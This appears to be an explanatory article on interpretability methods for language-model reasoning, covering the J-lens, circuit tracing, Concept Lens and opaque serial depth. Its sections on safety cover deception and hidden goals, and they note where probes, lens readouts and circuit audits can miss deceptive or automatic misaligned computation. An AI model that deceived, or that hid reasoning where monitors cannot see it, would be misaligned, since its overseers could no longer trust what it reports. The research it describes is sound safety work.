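# Choosing the unit of explanation for a language model's reasoning: single activations, circuits, sentences and whole runs

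## How a model's computation is laid out, and what counts as a unit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The most capable models write a long stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network gets from its input to its output, using both the numbers inside it and the text it writes. Safety researchers are particularly interested in this work because they want to detect a model that is planning something it has not stated or deceiving the people it works for.

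A language model's reasoning is spread across the network, so every method of explaining it has to divide the computation into pieces and choose one kind of piece to explain, called the unit of explanation. The unit may be a single vector of numbers, a mechanism that spans many vectors, a sentence of the written reasoning, or the whole run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps). A small unit may not contain the model's plan, while a large one may contain the plan without showing which part of the computation produced it. Researchers have not settled which unit to use, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) lists the unit of analysis, with a question mark, among the things that make reasoning models hard to interpret.

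### The grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's computation fits on a grid. Each column is a token position in the text, and each row is a layer, one of the model's successive processing stages, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell holds one activation, the vector the model computes at that layer for that position, which is often thousands of numbers long.

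Each token has its own column of layers and enters at the bottom as a vector. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study of Anthropic's Claude models, the residual stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer. By the last layer, a fixed matrix can convert it directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, which predicts the next token. The model picks a token from that prediction, appends it to the text as a new column, and begins another pass.

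Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions, and without it the columns would be isolated from each other. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains it with three vectors. Each position produces a key, which works like an index entry for the information there, and a value, which is the information itself. A later position forms a query, which the layer matches against the earlier keys. The layer then adds the values to the later position's residual stream in proportion to the match. Information therefore moves up through the layers in the residual stream and across positions through attention. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. They get this number by multiplying 8 attention heads (parallel units that each do their own matching) per layer by 80 layers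 and 100 earlier positions.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyses maths solutions that average 4,208 tokens. The model that wrote them has 48 layers, so a solution of average length fills about 202,000 cells.

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, was the first method to translate activations into words layer by layer. It applies the model's final output step to the activation at an intermediate layer. In GPT-2, the lower layers often gave shallow guesses at the next word, and the guesses improved in higher layers, coming close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

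### Up the layers and along the text

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of reasoning a model can carry out in one forward pass, and it is the same for easy and hard tokens. Attention to earlier positions does not lift this limit, because each layer reads those positions only at its own depth, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes. Layer 20 can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 20, but nothing they computed in later layers. Those later results can reach the earlier layers only through the text. When the model writes a token, the result of the full pass becomes input to the first layer at the next position, and every layer can then process it.

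Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) used this fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. They calculated upper bounds of 11,662 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 4,490 for the 1B version. A longer chain of thought adds a great deal of serial computation but hardly changes these numbers, since the extra steps pass through the text. They also cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow computations cannot solve certain planning problems. This suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning inside one pass, though it doesn't rule out short plans. The argument assumes that the written tokens mean what they appear to mean, and Brown-Cohen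 and colleagues accept that heavy training on reasoning tasks could weaken this assumption.

The standard design has a fixed number of layers, but a looped transformer sends the vector through the same layers several times, so a column is taller than the layer count suggests. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that OpenAI had used this technique in part of its Astra model, and that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, still think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's earlier models is possible. Full latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its own vectors back to itself in place of words, would be a bigger departure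 from the standard design. Depth would then grow with every hidden step, and text would no longer be the only way to carry information from the top of the grid back to the bottom.

### Four candidate units

The smallest candidate unit is one activation, a single cell. A researcher can translate it into words or train a small classifier, called a probe, to score it for a property such as deception.

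A circuit includes several cells and the influences between them. Its parts are usually features, which are directions in activation space that represent concepts. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of the circuit a model uses to complete "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries a *Michael* feature to the second position, where the layers merge it with *Jordan* and retrieve *plays basketball* from the model's weights. A second attention head then carries that result to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball".

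A sentence of written reasoning is a much larger unit. In the maths solutions, a sentence averages 29 tokens, or about 1,400 cells, and a solution has about 144 sentences. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a single forward pass is too small a unit for a model that takes its own output as input. They say sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. Macar and colleagues, a team that shares members with Bogdan's, compare the role of the chain of thought in a reasoning model to that of activations in a forward pass.

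The largest unit is a whole run. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls one run of an agent an episode. Its transcript is a sequence of steps, each containing reasoning that ends in a tool call and the result of that call. Some behaviour may be visible only at this scale, such as an agent pursuing a hidden side task through actions that look harmless individually. Models also pick their tokens partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to quite different runs, which is why Macar and colleagues recommend studying the distribution over many runs.

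### Whether one late activation can stand in for the rest

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that, through attention, the vector at the final position can combine information from all earlier positions. A single cell near the end might therefore carry everything that matters, in which case the easiest unit to study would also be the best one. Experiments suggest that models do compute something like a running assessment. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), probes predicted which steps of a chain of thought matter most, even before the model had written the steps that follow, and activations carried more of this information than the text did. But the signal was spread across layers, so a single cell would give only part of it.

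A position in the model may have access to information that it hasn't fetched yet. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B short prompts such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" They allowed only a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers to attend to the name. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers. Windows in the second half worked, and two groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end, did most of the fetching. Until then the name stayed at its own position. A readout of the final position at layer 10 would presumably have missed the name, even though the model went on to produce it.

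He and colleagues found that the tokens in between generally did not store the name, except when they described the person correctly and closely ("a physicist" for Einstein). But when the researchers cut these tokens' attention to the name, the model failed almost half the time to copy the exact word and gave a related one, such as "George" for "Orwell". So a cell can contribute to an answer without containing it, and failing to read the answer from a cell is only weak evidence that the cell played no part. This result comes from one fairly small model on a very simple task, and longer reasoning may store more information in the later columns.

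### Planning and deception as links between places

Researchers say a language model is planning when it represents a future output and that representation shapes the choices before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires the representation to cause the model both to produce a particular token or concept more than one position ahead and to write a context that leads up to it. In the paper's simplest example, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 continues with "an" because features for *accountant* are already active and favour the matching article. The paper contrasts this with "The capital of Texas is Austin", where the model may well represent *Austin* at the word "Texas" but would write "is" regardless, so the representation doesn't affect the text in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning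 in Language Models* (2025) applies much the same definition to a single layer and position, where a feature must encode the future token and changing that feature must alter tokens that come before the future token.

Deception is a statement that the model represents as false or misleading and makes in order to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Because such intent is hard to establish, Hollinsworth and colleagues look instead for what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief: the context plainly establishes the fact, as when a tool has just returned it; the model gives the other answer once the researchers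 remove the pressure to lie; or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. This narrower target excludes an agent that truthfully reports the tests it passed and doesn't mention the rest.

Both definitions describe a relation between places. In a plan, the cell that represents a future word influences the words leading up to that word. In a lie, a statement contradicts a belief held elsewhere, perhaps in a tool result thousands of tokens back or in the weights. Full deception also involves an aim. One cell could hold traces of both sides of such a relation, but to show that one side affects the other, a researcher has to look at more than that cell, or change it and observe the effects elsewhere.

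### Four tests for a unit

To represent something, a feature has to carry information about it. Beckmann and Queloz break this requirement into sensitivity and specificity, using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive in that it responded to references to the bridge in many languages and in images. It also reached its strongest activations only for that bridge, which suggests it was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge and not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

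A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from an activation, but not that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes on the line break, before the second line begins. In the largest models of three families, the probes could decode the coming rhyme. They then patched the line-break activation, replacing it with one from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched up to 63% of the completions to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it did almost nothing, while patching the rhyme word at the end of the first line worked at every layer. In those two models, then, a probe on the line break finds what looks like a plan in an activation that has little effect on the rhyme.

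A unit of explanation should let us distinguish a behaviour from things that look like it. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens but, as Hanna and Ameisen note, doesn't need to plan. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception from plain error, role-play, a prompt that has actually changed what the model believes, and conditioned reflex, as in a model that learned in training to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Sometimes the text isn't enough to tell whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a case in which two models deny having the same hidden goal in the same form of transcript, and only one of them is lying.

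Finally, the unit has to be practical to read with the compute available. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of agents, the language models that monitored transcripts needed orders of magnitude more compute than probes. Tracing a circuit of features requires auxiliary networks, and Ma and Rui describe training them as effectively a second training run, although other researchers can reuse the networks afterwards. Bogdan and colleagues measured the importance of each sentence by generating 100 continuations from that point, which comes to about 14,400 for a solution of average length. Checking every step of every deployed agent leaves room for little more than a probe or a lightweight text monitor, but several thousand reruns may be worthwhile when investigating a single serious incident.

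## Silent multi-step reasoning, read one position at a time

Working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has takes two steps, identifying the animal as a spider and then recalling how many legs spiders have. A language model can answer in a single token with no written reasoning, in which case the intermediate step exists only in its activations. These "two-hop" questions are a good test for methods that read one activation, because researchers know in advance which unwritten word to look for, in this case "spider".

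*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding such words. The J-lens takes the activation at one layer and one token position and returns a ranked list of words. On average across many contexts, that activation makes the model more likely to write these words, either immediately or later in the text.

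### The averaged Jacobian

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If a researcher slightly changes one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the change passes up through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. The final-layer vectors at position t and at every later position t′ then shift a little. The Jacobian records how much each number in a final-layer vector moves per unit of change in each number of the original activation. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

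$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and $h_{L,t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer, L, and position t′. The mean runs over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by that matrix and then applies the model's own output step:

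$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the model's output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it, and softmax converts the resulting token scores into probabilities. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the older logit lens. The logit lens in effect treats the middle layers as if they already used the last layer's coordinates, and the averaged Jacobian corrects for the difference between the two sets of coordinates.

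A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. An activation that represents a spider may generally make the model more likely to say "spider", but in a question about legs it also pushes the model toward "8", and in a story it might push toward "web". Averaging over prompts keeps the general effect and cancels much of the prompt-specific ones. Averaging over later positions makes it possible to detect a word even when the model isn't about to say it.

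*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes this more precise by splitting the lens into a part that all contexts share and an averaged remainder. The remainder is only as large as the overlap between how independently chosen contexts respond to the same input. In the paper's simplified model, effects that stay consistent across contexts and from token to token dominate the lens. The lens is therefore least suited to showing a meaning that an activation has in only one unusual situation.

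*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the average to ordinary regression. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the average final-layer vector from position t onward. Real activations are not Gaussian and the network is not linear, but in Qwen3-8B the errors from both sources shrank toward the output. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that readouts from roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers were mostly noise. In the last few layers the lens just shows the next token, so the informative band runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

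*R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changed how the calculation passes backward through the network and got clearer readouts from early layers, including some relevant concepts that the J-lens missed. The J-lens may work less well on very small models. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open how the structure they found depends on model size.

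### Swapping a spider for an ant

In the best-known example, the model must complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped this representation for another to test whether the model uses it.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer, a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" vector and how much along the "ant" vector, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation alone. If $V$ holds the two vectors as columns and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are $c = V^\dagger h$ and the new activation is

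$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where σ swaps the two entries of $c$. After the swap, the model's top prediction changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the true middle step for a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A similar swap of a planned rhyme word changed an earlier word in the line.

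The "spider" vector might already contain some "8", in which case swapping in "ant" would also bring in the answer 6. To test this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the middle step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

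A second check used vectors that did not come from the lens. For each middle step, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then split this average into a J-space component, the closest match they could build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors (here 25), and a remainder. The J-space component held only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it produced the new answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space component at its original value. Most of the remainder's effect therefore also appears to pass through directions that the lens can read.

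In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it. The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that don't line up with the vectors for number tokens, but the experiment doesn't show which.

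### A sum worked out across the layers

Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the final token in every layer, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. None of the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the first third of the layers. They later reached the top of the lens's list in the order the calculation needs them, with 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

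The researchers also took the average activation from prompts in which the first step gave some other number, subtracted the average from prompts in which it gave 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This flipped the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect at earlier or later layers. The same change to the second step worked at around layer 79, and a change to the final value worked only near the top. A single readout of this column would therefore show one stage of the calculation, depending on the layer.

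Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that later layers compute with these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top prediction, because the model still added 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made it 133, because the model doubled 63 before adding 7. The word "doubled" also appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

The lens did not show the whole calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The number 2 also never appeared as its own word. When Gurnee and colleagues graphed how lens words influenced each other in this sum, most of the influence on the output ran through parts of the activations that did not correspond to lens words. They describe such graphs as a partial account of the computation.

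### One cell read, many cells changed

A readout uses one cell of the grid, but a swap usually changes many. In the two-hop experiments, the researchers exchanged the concepts at every token position and over several layers. This makes sense because a later position can use attention to retrieve the original concept from any position that still has it. But a successful swap only shows that the "spider" direction matters somewhere in the prompt, not that the cell someone read was necessary for the answer or that changing it alone would have been enough to change the answer. Patching the sum comes closer to testing a snapshot, because it changed one layer at a time.

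A word can also appear in a readout without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model now said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. A single readout containing "Spanish" therefore doesn't show whether the word is affecting what the model is doing.

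The role of a word also depends on the layer. In one test, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the informative band hardly affected how well the model named France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. Removing the vector from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early representation seems to help the model keep track of what to avoid, and the late one seems to help it produce the word.

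Looking at only one position can also miss things. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and silently working out 3² − 2. In their example, fruit words filled the readout at one fragment of the word "crookedly", and the answer to the calculation appeared at the word "on". Where one of these two tasks appeared in the lens, the other also appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. A reader who checked only one of these tokens would probably conclude that the model was doing only one of the two tasks.

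A cell holds few separate ideas. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but when the model read lists of unrelated words, only one or two of those words were present at a single layer, and about six across the whole band. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suspect that 25 is too high a count of ideas, because the lens extracts output tokens and several tokens can name aspects of the same thing. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the study.

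An experiment on attention heads provides more direct evidence that the movement of information between cells matters. Gurnee and colleagues added a concept to the activations in the user's message, then asked the model whether it had detected an implanted thought. The model reported the concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads best suited to copying J-space content between positions lowered the rate to 9%, while switching off random heads at the same layers did not lower it. The model's answer therefore depended on moving the concept between positions, which a readout at either position would not show. In their instructions to an automated investigator, they recommend giving more weight to an idea that appears at several layers or at several nearby positions.

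### Counts the lens does not show

The clearest case of a computation that the lens misses comes from text with a fixed line width. To continue such text, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line so that it can break the line in the right place. Sonnet 4.5 does this well, but the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break.

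When the model was asked how long the line was, it answered 46, number tokens appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered F, and the swap changed the answer to S. Numbers appeared at even more positions in this task, although the model never wrote one. Across eleven passages, the model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it in a further step.

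Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people can turn their attention to something they normally do automatically. They also mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They tentatively suggest that the J-space has similar blind spots.

The line-wrapping result means that a readout with no sign of deception is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour might run outside the J-space if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic. They also can't predict which computations will use the J-space. They chose tasks where the difference between flexible and automatic processing seemed clear, but it isn't clear for many tasks of practical interest.

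In the informative band, the J-space also never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. But a component that holds little of the variance can still strongly affect the model's output. When the model had to name an item it had thought of, the J-space component of a concept held only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it moved the new item into the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93% did so in 5% of trials. The low share of variance reflects how much of the activation the lens leaves undescribed, and some of that will be irrelevant to any given question.

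Removing J-space content altogether shows more clearly what depends on it. The researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, probably because writing the steps saves the model from holding intermediate results internally. If so, the lens would be most useful for reasoning the model doesn't write out.

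*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* recommends distinguishing the J-space from the model's actual "cognitive space", which the J-space may usefully approximate. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say their lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture. For example, they do not know whether the early layers lack content of this kind or the lens fails to read it. They also cannot make sense of some readouts in the middle layers.

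### Mostly short-range influence

The formula for the lens gives equal weight to every pair of positions, but the influence itself is very uneven. Yan and colleagues measured it in Qwen3-8B with a quantity they call Jacobian energy, the squared size of the Jacobian between a source position t and a target position t′:

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2$$

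A small fraction of the position pairs accounted for most of the energy in each layer, and this concentration increased with depth. The strongest pairs fell into two groups. In one, the target was at or near the source position, so the activation mainly affected the next few tokens. The other involved a few positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

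This suggests that the lens mostly captures immediate effects, although its description says "now or later." The original setup also used 128-token prompts, which can only reveal effects up to 127 tokens ahead. The averaging therefore never measured influence over thousands of tokens, the distance over which an agent might carry out a plan. A researcher can still apply the finished lens anywhere in a long transcript, and it may well show a concept that matters much later.

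Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and tested it on six kinds of task, counting the cells whose top ten words included a known intermediate concept. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average from 18.7 cells to 22.1, so the weaker pairs seem to add mostly noise. On the two-hop questions, however, the count barely changed, going from 16.6 to 16.4. A lens built only from pairs with the same source and target position did worse on these questions, at 13.3 cells, while one that excluded those pairs scored 16.8. This suggests that reading the middle step of a two-hop question relies on influence that crosses positions, even though most of the energy is local. The study covers one model, and Yan and colleagues describe it as work in progress.

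### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token. It shows "prompt injection" as two entries, and a longer word may appear only as its first fragment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a readout containing "photo", which could stand for photoperiodism or several other words.

Gurnee and colleagues made a first attempt at a remedy with the template lens. It averages activations from passages that lead up to a given word and uses the average as that word's vector, so someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid the fixed list with a method called Concept Lens. It takes high-ranking tokens from a J-lens readout and has the model complete them into phrases, with the original prompt in view. It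 then puts each phrase into a fixed piece of text, derives a vector from the model's activations on the words after the phrase, and scores that vector against the activation under study. In one example, the model needed the concept of a black hole to arrive at "event horizon". At that point, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

Gong and colleagues tested five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each hinting at an unstated concept of more than one token. They counted a prompt as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten anywhere in the middle band of layers. Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens.

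Much of this advantage comes from vocabulary, since the template lens's list contained only 25.7% of the target concepts. When the researchers gave every method the correct phrase as a candidate, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80–99% of prompts and the template lens for 68–81%. The main weakness of Concept Lens is therefore in generating the right phrase as a candidate.

The proposal step could produce a plausible phrase from the prompt alone, since the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time when given the prompt and the correct first token. The separate scoring step guards against this. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation, the ranking shifted toward the concept that fitted the new activation.

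They also swapped the derived vectors, as in the spider experiment. Depending on the model and the starting lens, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the top ten in 28–61% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required the new answer to come first. Gong and colleagues caution that a model may solve some of these prompts without representing the expected concept, in which case a readout that doesn't find the concept would be correct.

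Longer phrases can reveal differences that don't appear in the model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered that Noor is the youngest in both of a pair of puzzles, although the statements in one puzzle contradicted each other. Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

The output is still a ranked list, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. This matters more for deception than for arithmetic, because "false" and "user" could equally mean that the model is misleading the user or that the user has made a mistake. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in full sentences, can express such relations, but they take more resources to build and are more likely to add details that the activation doesn't contain.

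## A planned rhyme, traced as a circuit

A list of words read from one activation doesn't show which of them led to the others. Circuit tracing is meant to record those influences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The best-known case is a rhyming couplet in which Haiku seems to choose a rhyme before it starts writing the second line.

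### Building the graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately using many artificial neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a wiring diagram of neurons is hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for a recognisable concept.

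A feature at layer ℓ reads the residual stream there, and can add to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate approximation and penalises active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 22%.

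Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. Small errors also build up from layer to layer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They copy the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to each earlier one) and rescaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, though it may use a different mechanism.

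With those parts fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear, and the researchers can draw it as a graph. Most nodes are features, each at a particular layer and token position. The other nodes are the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation, summed over all the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Like the J-lens, this calculation uses a Jacobian, but one taken from a single prompt with the nonlinear parts frozen. The edges therefore keep the prompt-specific effects that the J-lens averages away.

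Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

They keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output token. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Finally, they read text that activates each remaining feature, label the feature, and group similar features by hand.

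Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### Checking the graph against the model

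An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested these by changing features in Haiku itself. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their original value, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

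The test method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the model. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues apply the change over a range of layers and hold everything else in that range at its original value. Within that range, the direct effects have to match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

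In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another and the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

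### What a graph leaves out

Each graph explains one output token on a single prompt, so a researcher who wants to know why a model wrote a whole sentence has to choose which of the sentence's tokens to trace, or trace several and compare them.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. When asked what year World War II ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that were active on option B, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

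Error terms leave another gap because they feed into the graph but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. When the researchers traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't find where the refusal came from. Graphs also show only active features, but a behaviour may depend on a feature being suppressed.

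The layer of a node can also mislead. For the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer showed seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model finished that step in its first layer.

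Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. They warn that finding no problem in an audit of this kind would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

Parameter decomposition doesn't use an imitation network. It splits the model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and tries to find a split in which the model needs only a few of them to process each input. The unit of explanation is then a component of the weights rather than a feature of the activations, and it can include the weights that direct attention.

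### "Rabbit" at the line break

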